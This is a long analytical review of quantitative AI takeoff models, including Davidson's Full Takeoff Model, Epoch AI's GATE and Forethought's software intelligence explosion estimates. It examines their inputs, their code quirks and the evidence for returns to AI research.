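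| Automated share (f) | AI matches people on each task | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.67 | Unlimited AI, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 720 |

With σ = 0.67, the tasks that AI can't yet do are only a mild bottleneck as research nears full automation. AI that does 99% of research tasks can raise research effort a millionfold if there is enough of it. Davidson bases this value of σ on evidence that he calls only weakly relevant.

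Physical capital is a second limit, and it remains even when AI does every cognitive task. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional capital would multiply world output by about 6 and hardware research by about 100. If capital does 50% of the tasks in production and 30% in hardware research, these limits imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and cognitive work of about 0.7 in production and 0.8 in hardware research. In software research, the chips that run experiments play the same role as laboratory equipment.

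### A gap of four orders of magnitude

In July 2022, the largest publicly known training run was for Google's language model PaLM, which took about 3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Davidson's median guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task (which he calls AGI) would need 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. He based this figure mostly on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with brains and evolution, and added a factor of ten because Cotra was forecasting a slightly easier milestone. AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 operations, so AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute.

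Davidson defends this number with several kinds of conflicting evidence. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. If crossing from 20% to 100% takes two more improvements of that size, the gap is about five orders of magnitude. Similarly, an extrapolation of language models' test scores put the first benchmark above 90% four or five orders of magnitude before the last, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

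Comparing brain sizes gives a much smaller estimate of the gap. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, a 10% larger human brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A brain ten times larger is about 24 successive 10% increases, or about 110 points, which would surely take someone from doing few jobs to doing nearly all of them. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. This estimate extrapolates a correlation among ordinary people far beyond any brain that has ever existed. It also ignores how uneven machines' abilities are. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally.

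The gap could be smaller if companies find it so awkward to hand over parts of a job that AI does little until it can do the whole job. It could exceed five orders of magnitude if the hardest tasks require training on projects that last months, while the easy ones require only seconds. Davidson settles on four, which is a reasonable compromise, but considers anything from one (a tenfold increase) to eight (a hundred-millionfold increase) plausible.

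### How eight years became three

The simplest estimate of takeoff time divides the size of the gap by the speed at which developers cross it. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, developers can cross the first quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips in a single training run. The other three require more chips, better chips and better software. Rising human investment adds about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

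Davidson then added complications one at a time:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple arithmetic | 8 years |
| Human investment only, full simulation | 12 years |
| Adding automation of research and production | 5 years |
| Varying the inputs at random | 4 years (median) |
| Allowing AI research to be easier to automate than other work | 3 years (median) |

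The full simulation is slower at first because it includes bottlenecks that the arithmetic leaves out. Automation then makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast. The next reduction comes from Davidson's sampling method. He ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and redrew any set which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This excluded draws that combined a very large gap with easily trained AGI, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The final reduction, of one year, occurs because AI may already be doing much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of the work in the wider economy.

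In the published results, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years and the median date for full automation is 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical summary on the model's website, gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045. These differences are small compared with the spread of simulated outcomes, in which a tenth of takeoffs last less than 0.8 years and another tenth last more than 12.5 years.

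Davidson also gave personal probabilities, which allow for delays and sudden jumps that the simulation leaves out. The median stayed at three years, but the spread widened, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years. The simulations give about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts under a year. Davidson raised this to about 25%, mostly because AI's ability might jump suddenly, which would carry it across even a large gap.

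Davidson expected superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks, less than a year after full automation. AI would multiply the labour in software research by more than ten. Since software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, the next doubling might take a month or less. Long training runs or a shortage of chips for experiments could slow this down, but Davidson still thought a year would be enough. He later studied whether software can keep accelerating by itself at Forethought. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the predicted path to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but far too steep to ski down.

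### The inputs that matter most

Davidson changed the inputs one at a time and found that the training requirement for AGI affects takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

A low requirement speeds up takeoff in two ways. It leaves less room for a large gap, since the 20% level must lie above what current systems can do. It also means that AI reaches 20% while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, so a developer can increase its training compute tenfold in about two years just by buying a larger share. Much of the speed of the fastest takeoffs in this model therefore comes from a one-time increase in spending rather than from a feedback loop.

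The losses from many researchers working at once and the returns to software research come next in importance. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) ranks only sixth, even though it greatly changes the limits on research effort. This is because AI in this model automates the remaining tasks as soon as training runs are large enough, so a bottleneck lasts only a few years. If some tasks could not be automated for decades, σ would matter far more.

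### What the code does to the early tasks

The code derives the training requirement for every task from two inputs: the requirement for full automation, T, and the gap. Let u be the seventh root of the gap. AI can do a given share of tasks when effective compute reaches T/u^k, where k is 4 for half of the tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10% and 9.5 for 5%. The code interpolates between these points on a logarithmic scale.

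This shortcut has an odd consequence. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much training as Davidson thought, while the requirement at 20% stays the same. The gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the requirements change as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Original requirement | Requirement if the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
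| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

In the model, making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest ones about ten times easier, so investors recognize AI's potential about two and a half years sooner. Takeoff then lasts 8.6 years. Changing the code to hold the requirements for the easiest tasks fixed lengthens it to 11 years.

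Davidson defends the rule by arguing that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% level, they are probably close together below it too. That is a fair presumption when we know nothing else, but it doesn't help when we have evidence specifically about the hardest tasks, for example that they need a different kind of training that takes more compute. The rule also conflicts with Davidson's own expectation that going from 1% to 20% would take at least about as much extra compute as going from 20% to 100%. At the best-guess settings, the code makes the first stretch less than half as long as the second.

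The flaw can be repaired in a few lines, but it casts doubt on one of Davidson's more general conclusions. He argues that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because weaker AI has more time to help build it. That follows if only the gap changes, but whatever widens the gap may also change other inputs. If the later tasks are hard to automate because work in most organisations is hard to divide between people and machines, then σ is probably lower too, and extra compute at runtime may be a poor substitute for a better model. With a gap of seven orders of magnitude, σ of 0.44 and no such substitution, the same simulation gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

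### A slow takeoff the model leaves out

Davidson also concludes that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He argues that huge profits from partial automation would attract enough investment to automate the rest. But investment in the simulation follows preset growth rates, so it cannot collapse. If AI automated the easy fifth of cognitive work, then stalled for lack of good training data on the rest, and investors lost patience, takeoff could last decades even if full automation ultimately required only modest compute.

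Davidson acknowledges that leaving out data is a serious limitation that could make takeoff slower or faster, and calls the investment assumptions "hacky". A later model, *GATE* (2025), at least adds costs for expanding computing capacity quickly. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, published with Davidson's encouragement, offers five more arguments for longer timelines.

New kinds of work are harder to include in the model. If people take up new tasks after 2020, automating everything they did in 2020 would not automate all the work in the later economy. Davidson suggests raising the training requirement to cover the new tasks and lowering σ. But which tasks people invent depends on how quickly AI spreads, which the model is supposed to predict, so someone would have to forecast the takeoff before choosing the inputs.

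Davidson himself raises another reason for caution, which is historical. AI took decades to progress from amateur to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, so crossing the human range in nearly all paid cognitive work within ten years would be much faster. He replies that investment grew more slowly in those cases and AI was not helping with the research. The relevant range may also be narrower, since it excludes people who are too unskilled to be paid for the work. These are good reasons why progress might be faster this time, but they don't show that the transition will take three years.

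### The inputs in late 2026

The assumption about chips looks too cautious. Davidson assumes that after investors wake up, world spending on chips doubles about every three years and computation per dollar initially grows at a similar rate. Together these would double the world's computing power about every eighteen months. In the estimate that Trammell and Korinek use, the capacity of Nvidia's chips doubled about every ten months over the six years to early 2026. Nvidia's growth overstates the world's, especially if its chips displaced others. But much of that growth came when, by Davidson's own estimate, AI could do less than 1% of cognitive work, so the rush of investment began before AI reached the 6% mark.

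In this model, an early rush brings forward the date when AI reaches 20%, but it also uses up some of the easy scaling that would otherwise speed up the stretch from 20% to 100%. It can therefore make full automation arrive sooner but the takeoff last longer.

Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which already looked slow in 2023. Most measurements suggested a doubling time of one to two years, and his own argument about superintelligence relied on about one year. A faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. The idea that extra thinking time can replace some training has held up better. Models that reason at length before answering have become common since 2024, though nobody knows how much training this can replace on the hardest tasks.

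The forecast dates have been tested only weakly. In the main set of simulations, AI had a 1% chance of being able to automate all cognitive work by September 2025, and in the set with lower training requirements it had a 10% chance by the start of 2027. So the absence of full automation by December 2026 counts only slightly against the second set and hardly at all against the first. No one has directly tested the four-order-of-magnitude gap, because measuring it would require AI systems at both ends.

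## GATE: investment and automation across the economy

In the Full Takeoff Model, investment in AI follows preset growth rates. In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in March 2025, a decision-maker that economists call a social planner chooses how much to invest. The planner stands in for all the world's households and firms, and it foresees automation. Each year, it divides world output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, following the plan that makes a typical household best off over the long run.

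GATE runs the same loop from investment to automation and back, in three modules that cover AI development, task automation and the wider economy.

### From investment to effective compute

The AI development module uses an idea production function whose input is dollars instead of researchers. For software efficiency, S,

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−β) × Λ

Here I is yearly spending on software research and θ is a constant. Λ is a brake that falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency. Λ is down to one half when software is 100 times as efficient. Hardware follows the same equation, with a ceiling at 100,000 times its starting level. (The *GATE* paper writes φ for β.)

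The stock of effective compute, C, then changes at the rate

dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + (new computing power) × S

The middle term means that 30% of chips wear out each year. Better software improves all chips, while better hardware improves only new ones. The Full Takeoff Model also includes this difference, although Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, believed that nobody had modelled it before GATE.

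Chip factories take about two years to build, so GATE charges more per chip the faster the stock grows. If the chips added in a year amount to x times the existing stock, their price relative to normal is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

In GATE, adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price per chip, and adding twice that number costs 39 times the normal price. The supply of chips therefore can't jump overnight, even if spending does. From the model's starting stock, raising the yearly chip budget from $200 billion to $20 trillion buys only four times as many chips.

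### From effective compute to automated tasks

The automation module converts the size of the largest training run into the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C_T − 30.6) / 5.9

C_T is the training run's effective compute, adjusted for AI that thinks longer before answering. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and this share doesn't rise until C_T passes 10^30.6 operations. It then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in C_T, reaching 100% at 10^36.5. Extra thinking time can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, so a training run of 10^34 would be enough, though running the AI would then take more compute. Epoch AI took the 10^36.5 figure from Cotra's report, which is also the main basis for Davidson's estimate, and considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible.

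AI also needs chips to run on. Doing one person's work takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. With the computing power that GATE assumes for the start of 2025, the world could run ten trillion AI workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

These tasks include physical ones, unlike Davidson's. GATE lets AI do them without robots, which Epoch AI lists among the model's unrealistic features.

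### From tasks to output

The macroeconomic module uses a standard production function:

output = A × K^0.35 × N^0.65

K is ordinary capital, and N is the combined work of people and AI across all tasks. A is the level of non-AI technology, which stays constant. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61, so the tasks that AI can't do limit N.

The evidence for that number is indirect, because Epoch AI derived it from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, not how easily one task replaces another. Benzell and Fradkin, in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, also object to using one elasticity for every pair of tasks. Benzell wonders how anyone would estimate the elasticity between trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

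The equations show why growth can be so fast. If AI labour is plentiful, ordinary capital grows by 3%, and AI's share of tasks rises from 30% to 38% within a year, output grows by 23%. Some of this growth comes from the AI itself, but much of it comes from people moving into the remaining tasks.

### The default run

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The launch post for *GATE* gave a figure of nearly $20 trillion. Output growth reaches 23% in 2027. Growth passes 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% when AI can do 50–70%. These figures suggest that AI can do roughly a third of all tasks in 2027, up from 10% at the start of 2025. The transition lasts about a decade.

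GATE doesn't produce a singularity. Once AI can do everything, output grows at a high but roughly steady rate, because A is fixed and both hardware and software have ceilings. A is fixed partly for convenience. Epoch AI explains that letting research improve A would often cause hyperbolic growth, and a planner who maximizes well-being can't sensibly compare plans that all lead to infinite consumption.

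### Spending before the returns arrive

Investment in Aghion and colleagues' model rises only after output has risen, because the saving rate is fixed. GATE's planner invests before output rises. The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could do all of that work, reaching that point a year sooner might be worth as much as $50 trillion, twice what the planner spends in 2025. The planner therefore moves money from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres while AI is still producing very little.

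Foresight also gives people a reason to save less. In GATE, a household that consumes ten times as much values an extra dollar about 4% as highly, so people who expect to be rich soon want to spend some of that wealth now. The planner also discounts the future by 5% a year. In the default run, the gain from earlier automation outweighs both effects.

Actual spending has moved in the same direction but on a much smaller scale. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the five largest cloud companies invested roughly $380 billion in 2025 and will invest an estimated $755 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is about one sixty-fifth of GATE's.

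Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that they can't fully explain it and that investors may see flaws in the model. That seems at least as likely as underinvestment, because GATE's planner is certain, as no real investor can be, that AI will eventually do every task.

### What slows the run down

GATE has three add-ons that make its projections more conservative. One reduces the returns that developers expect from research, since competitors and customers get many of the benefits. Another makes investors unsure how far automation can go, and the third stops workers from moving from automated tasks to other work.

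Cutting the expected returns to research to a tenth barely changes investment in 2025. If investors also see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, AI investment in 2025 falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. The simulation always continues to full automation, so investors become certain of full automation as soon as AI passes 30% of tasks. With all three add-ons switched on, output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth passes 30% a year only around full automation.

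Lower substitutability has less effect than one might expect. Potlogea and Ho find that even much stricter bottlenecks usually leave a large acceleration within the first five years. The production function suggests why. This table returns to the year in which AI goes from 30% to 38% of tasks:

| Elasticity between tasks | Output growth if workers can change tasks | Output growth if they can't |
|---|---|---|
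| σ = 0.61 (default) | 23% | 14% |
| σ = 0.17 (lowest in GATE's range) | 11% | 3% |

When σ is low, plentiful AI labour does almost nothing to make up for scarce human labour. Output still grows by 11% if workers can change tasks, because they move to the tasks where labour is scarce. If they can't move, a low σ removes nearly all of the acceleration. Potlogea and Ho's run with all three add-ons doesn't test this combination, because it keeps workers in place but leaves σ at its default. Both assumptions are extreme over several decades but less so over two or three years, since an accountant can't retrain as a surgeon or an electrician that quickly.

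Higher adjustment costs for chips mainly delay automation. If the exponent in the price formula is raised from 4 to 5, the top of GATE's range, a $20 trillion budget buys about 40% fewer chips in the first year. Because automation depends on the logarithm of compute, a shortfall of that size lowers automation by only about three percentage points, although the effect would build up if the shortfall recurred every year.

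### AI research without AI researchers

GATE represents the automation of AI research only indirectly. AI workers raise output, and a richer economy can spend more on research, but the equation for software has no term for AI researchers. GATE therefore includes the full economic feedback loop, but the technological feedback loop operates only through the budget of the whole economy.

This makes a large difference to the speed of software progress. Epoch AI starts with a parallelization exponent of 0.4 for human researchers and multiplies it by 0.35 to allow for price effects, which gives λ = 0.14 for money. A thousandfold increase in research spending, from $5 billion to $5 trillion a year, then makes software progress only 2.6 times as fast, whereas the same increase in researchers, with λ = 0.4, would make it 16 times as fast. The 0.35 multiplier makes sense while companies compete for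 a limited number of human experts, but much less sense once they can run more AI researchers on chips they already own.

As a result, GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense. Potlogea and Ho note that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the entire economy grew by about 1,000%. GATE also doesn't automate research outside AI, such as research on drugs or materials.

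### Broad automation or research first

Several of GATE's contributors, including Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, built into the model their view that AI can transform growth by doing work across the economy, whether or not it also transforms research. In their review of explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers. First, an AI workforce can grow with investment, which restores the increasing returns that population growth once provided. Second, that workforce can grow very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a short period raises output sharply by itself.

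In GATE's production function, increasing capital tenfold with the same labour raises output by a factor of 2.2, while increasing both tenfold raises output tenfold. AI research also starts as a tiny part of GATE's economy, with about $105 billion a year spent on hardware and software research, compared with $50 trillion in pay for all workers. So replacing every AI researcher would save very little compared with replacing workers in general.

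The best reply is that research can have much larger effects than its cost suggests. A small team might find a better training method in a few months and get more out of every AI chip in the world at once. Software research doesn't have to wait for new factories and robots, or for millions of firms to reorganize, so it could go through several doublings before broad automation was well under way, and then speed up that automation. GATE can't settle this disagreement because it leaves out this route. It supports the claim that broad automation would be enough for very fast growth, but not the claim that it would come first or matter more.

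Other objections apply to both routes. Erdil and Besiroglu's review considers nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the slow pace of automation, and the difficulty of making AI systems behave as intended, and argues that they are not decisive. GATE includes some bottlenecks but no regulation. *On not feeling the AGI* argues that leaving out legal and social obstacles avoids the questions that matter most if there is no takeoff.

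A commenter on the same post argues that GATE also leaves out the Baumol effect, the main objection from growth economists. As some goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on the goods that are still hard to produce, and those goods increasingly determine overall growth. GATE has bottlenecks between tasks but only one final product, so it can't show housing or medical care limiting growth once software is cheap. The *GATE* paper lists this among the features to add later.

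### How far to trust the numbers

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts that are useful mainly for their qualitative lessons and don't represent its own expectations. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand, because output would have to rise by nearly a quarter on average across industries from mining to cleaning.

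GATE's growth rates are also high compared with other models'. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists GATE's 30% alongside an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25–0.6%. In the most extreme scenario in a working paper by Jones, Sacher and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute (2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP, measured as in the US, grows by 15% a year. In GATE's default run, growth passes 20% with only 30% of tasks automated.

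The model also has numerical problems. The program finds the planner's best choices by starting with a guess and improving it step by step, and it sometimes settles on a wrong answer. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result persists. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the method "clunky" and warns that the add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable. The results are least reliable near and after full automation, when the planner stops training AI because there are no human tasks left to learn.

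In Epoch AI's experience, the most important inputs are the training requirement for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. In late 2026, the documentation still listed the 2025 defaults and described a full sensitivity analysis as forthcoming.

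## Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

GATE has no term for AI researchers who improve the software they run on. Other models focus almost entirely on this feedback loop, holding the stock of chips constant so that only software can improve. Chip deliveries would presumably continue after AI takes over research, but the assumption isolates the fastest route to a singularity, which doesn't have to wait for new factories. If software progress could keep accelerating without new chips, limits on hardware would do little to slow it down.

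Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with AI researchers who write papers. At first there is one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AIs on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and if the pattern continues, progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

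Ideas get harder to find, but on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. This is the condition that r exceeds 1.

### The same r at different speeds

With full automation, the time that software efficiency takes to double changes by a constant factor:

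time for the next doubling = 2^(β−λ) × time for the last one

The speed therefore depends on the difference between the exponents, not just on their ratio. In both rows of this table r is 1.5:

| λ | β | Each doubling takes | All doublings, if the first takes a year | All doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 7.7 years | about 8 months |
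| 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.4 years | about 3.4 months |

The transition could be abrupt even if r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within ten months. They think this may be similar to the recent yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined. If r were 3 instead, all the doublings would fit into less than three months.

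### Estimating r from human research

As long as people do most of the research, we have to estimate r from their results. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats output growth divided by input growth as only a rough estimate, and develops statistical methods that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps in progress. The chess program Stockfish is an unusually well-documented example. Between 2013 and 2024, its developers kept reducing the computation it needed to play at a given strength, and progress jumped in 2020 when they added a neural network.

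The results vary a good deal by field:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Forethought relies most on the computer vision estimate. Its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate allows for software progress slowing down instead of accelerating.

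Eth and Davidson add a crude estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this estimate especially cautiously.

Most of these figures measure how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Developers also improve AI software by refining models after their main training, and by using more efficient training to build more capable models instead of equally capable ones that need less computing power. Eth and Davidson think each of these could as much as double r, raising their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year and AI researchers on a fixed stock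 would not. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chance that software alone can sustain accelerating progress at about 50%.

### An estimate from inside the laboratories

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort in two ways. When they counted published papers, their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 3.2.

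They also looked at OpenAI's own research effort from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. About two-thirds of OpenAI's research budget went on compute and one-third on people. If each input matters in proportion to its cost,

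r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This r measures the returns to increasing staff and compute together. On a fixed stock of chips, AI can only increase the labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, and the two inputs combine as in the Cobb-Douglas case, the relevant r is a third as large. That takes the OpenAI figure down to about 0.3 and the central estimates from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6. (It is an open question whether enough AI labour could make up for scarce experiments: Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two versions of the same model.)

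The OpenAI estimate usefully measures the effort of a company that builds leading models, but it covers only about three years, assumes software improved at a constant rate, and ignores everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. Staff and computing power probably grew more slowly in universities, so including academic research would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise r. I would therefore take 0.3 as a sign that the compute correction matters a lot, not as a measurement of r.

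### What counts as research

Ideas move between fields, so it is hard to decide whose work to count. Language models use "residual connections", a design feature largely inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only language researchers misses that work, but counting all vision researchers too would include a lot of work irrelevant to language. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty when studying the falling price of light. Generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and the team gave up on constructing a matching series for research.

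Estimates of r can depend heavily on which researchers are counted. A new field starts with few people, so a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one, and dividing the same progress by faster growth in effort gives a lower r. Measuring effort by spending is no easier, because of the price effects that GATE also allows for.

Erdil and colleagues find that the data often can't show which measure of research effort is best. In many cases, no measure explains the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). This doesn't mean that research is useless, because when effort and efficiency both rise fairly steadily, there is little variation from which to learn how one affects the other.

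Measuring the output is hard too. The number of AI researchers that fit on a chip depends on how efficiently the software runs, but estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that nobody knows whether the returns to the two are similar. They also warn that some advances, such as the transformer (the design behind most language models), bring big gains in large training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on the growing supply of chips.

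The two exponents are even less certain than r. Ho and Whitfill's estimates from paper counts average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across the three fields. A λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio of the two exponents is still about right.

Using these exponents and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. With the same r but λ lowered to 0.6, it would take about three years. Their conclusion that progress would accelerate depends on r, the better-supported number, but the timing depends on exponents that the data can't separate.

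### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after full automation to estimate how many years of progress, at the pace of recent years, would fit into one year. The simulation starts with AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

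Companies have not reached this starting point, but they are moving towards it. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They also estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI needed as much computing power as current models. For a company with a few thousand researchers, 900 times as much labour would be equivalent to a few million researchers, which is within that range.

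A 900-fold increase in labour doesn't make progress 900 times faster, since copies duplicate each other's work and experiments still need chips. Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the initial speed-up:

- Five AI researchers gave direct answers that imply software progress about 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total was 28 times.
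- Other interviewees guessed that a tenth of the computing power would slow their work by 40%. Extrapolating from this gives 21 times.
- A simple formula gives 15 times. With λ = 0.6 and half of research effort coming from labour, the 30 copies speed up progress by 30^0.3 = 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast adds a factor of 30^0.5 = 5.5.

They settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They set the median below most of the estimates because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements. This caution seems sensible, especially since the estimates rely heavily on asking a handful of people to imagine a company unlike any that exists.

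### From 1.4 to 1.2 by way of 4

Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of r and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines on which to find new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
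| Researchers use up more of the easy ideas before full automation | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the initial one only because large upward and downward adjustments cancel. Each adjustment is a judgement, and a moderate change to any of them could move the median of r across the threshold of 1. With the range of 0.4 to 3.6 quoted earlier, the probability that r starts above 1 is about 58%.

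The adjustment for experiments, which lowers r from 4 to 3, looks small given that Davidson and Houlden elsewhere assume that compute supplies half of research effort. If compute for experiments grew at least as fast as the number of researchers, at least half of past progress was due to compute, and r should fall from 4 to 2 or less. The remaining adjustments would then bring it to about 0.8. They argue that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that growth in computing power has not increased the number of such experiments. That may be right, but whether the median r is above or below 1 then depends on this disputed point.

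The adjustment for capability, which is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, doubles r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models capability and efficiency separately, defining capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do and efficiency as research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Efficiency has lower returns than capability in 80% of the paper's random draws. Under these definitions, only efficiency can still improve once AI can do every research task, so the feedback loop would then depend on efficiency gains alone.

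### How far software is from its limits

Better software can only do so much with a given chip; no program will let a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden therefore put a limit on software efficiency, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above that of the first AI that fully automates research. Developers could eventually get as much from a given training run as they would have got, when that first AI appeared, from one between a million and ten thousand trillion times as large.

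The estimate has two stages, the first of which compares how efficiently AI and humans learn. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. If training the first AI that can fully automate AI research takes about 10^28 operations, that AI learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a human. Allowing for uncertainty, this first gap is two to six orders of magnitude.

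Human learning isn't optimal either. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 moments of experience in 30 years. By the rule of thumb for training language models, that is far too little data for a system of that size, and correcting the imbalance might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. People also spend much of their time learning things irrelevant to their work, and avoiding this could add a factor of 3 to 10. Better learning material could add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints might add 3 to 100. With gains from better learning algorithms, better coordination and differences between people, the total is 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice.

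These are good reasons to think the ceiling is well above human learning, but they are much weaker evidence for how far above, since multiplying seven guesses also multiplies their errors. The largest historical gain Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold improvement in GPT-2 training efficiency over three years. Reaching even their lowest ceiling would require going 10,000 times further.

### Three years of progress in one

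The simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times with randomly drawn inputs and found these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

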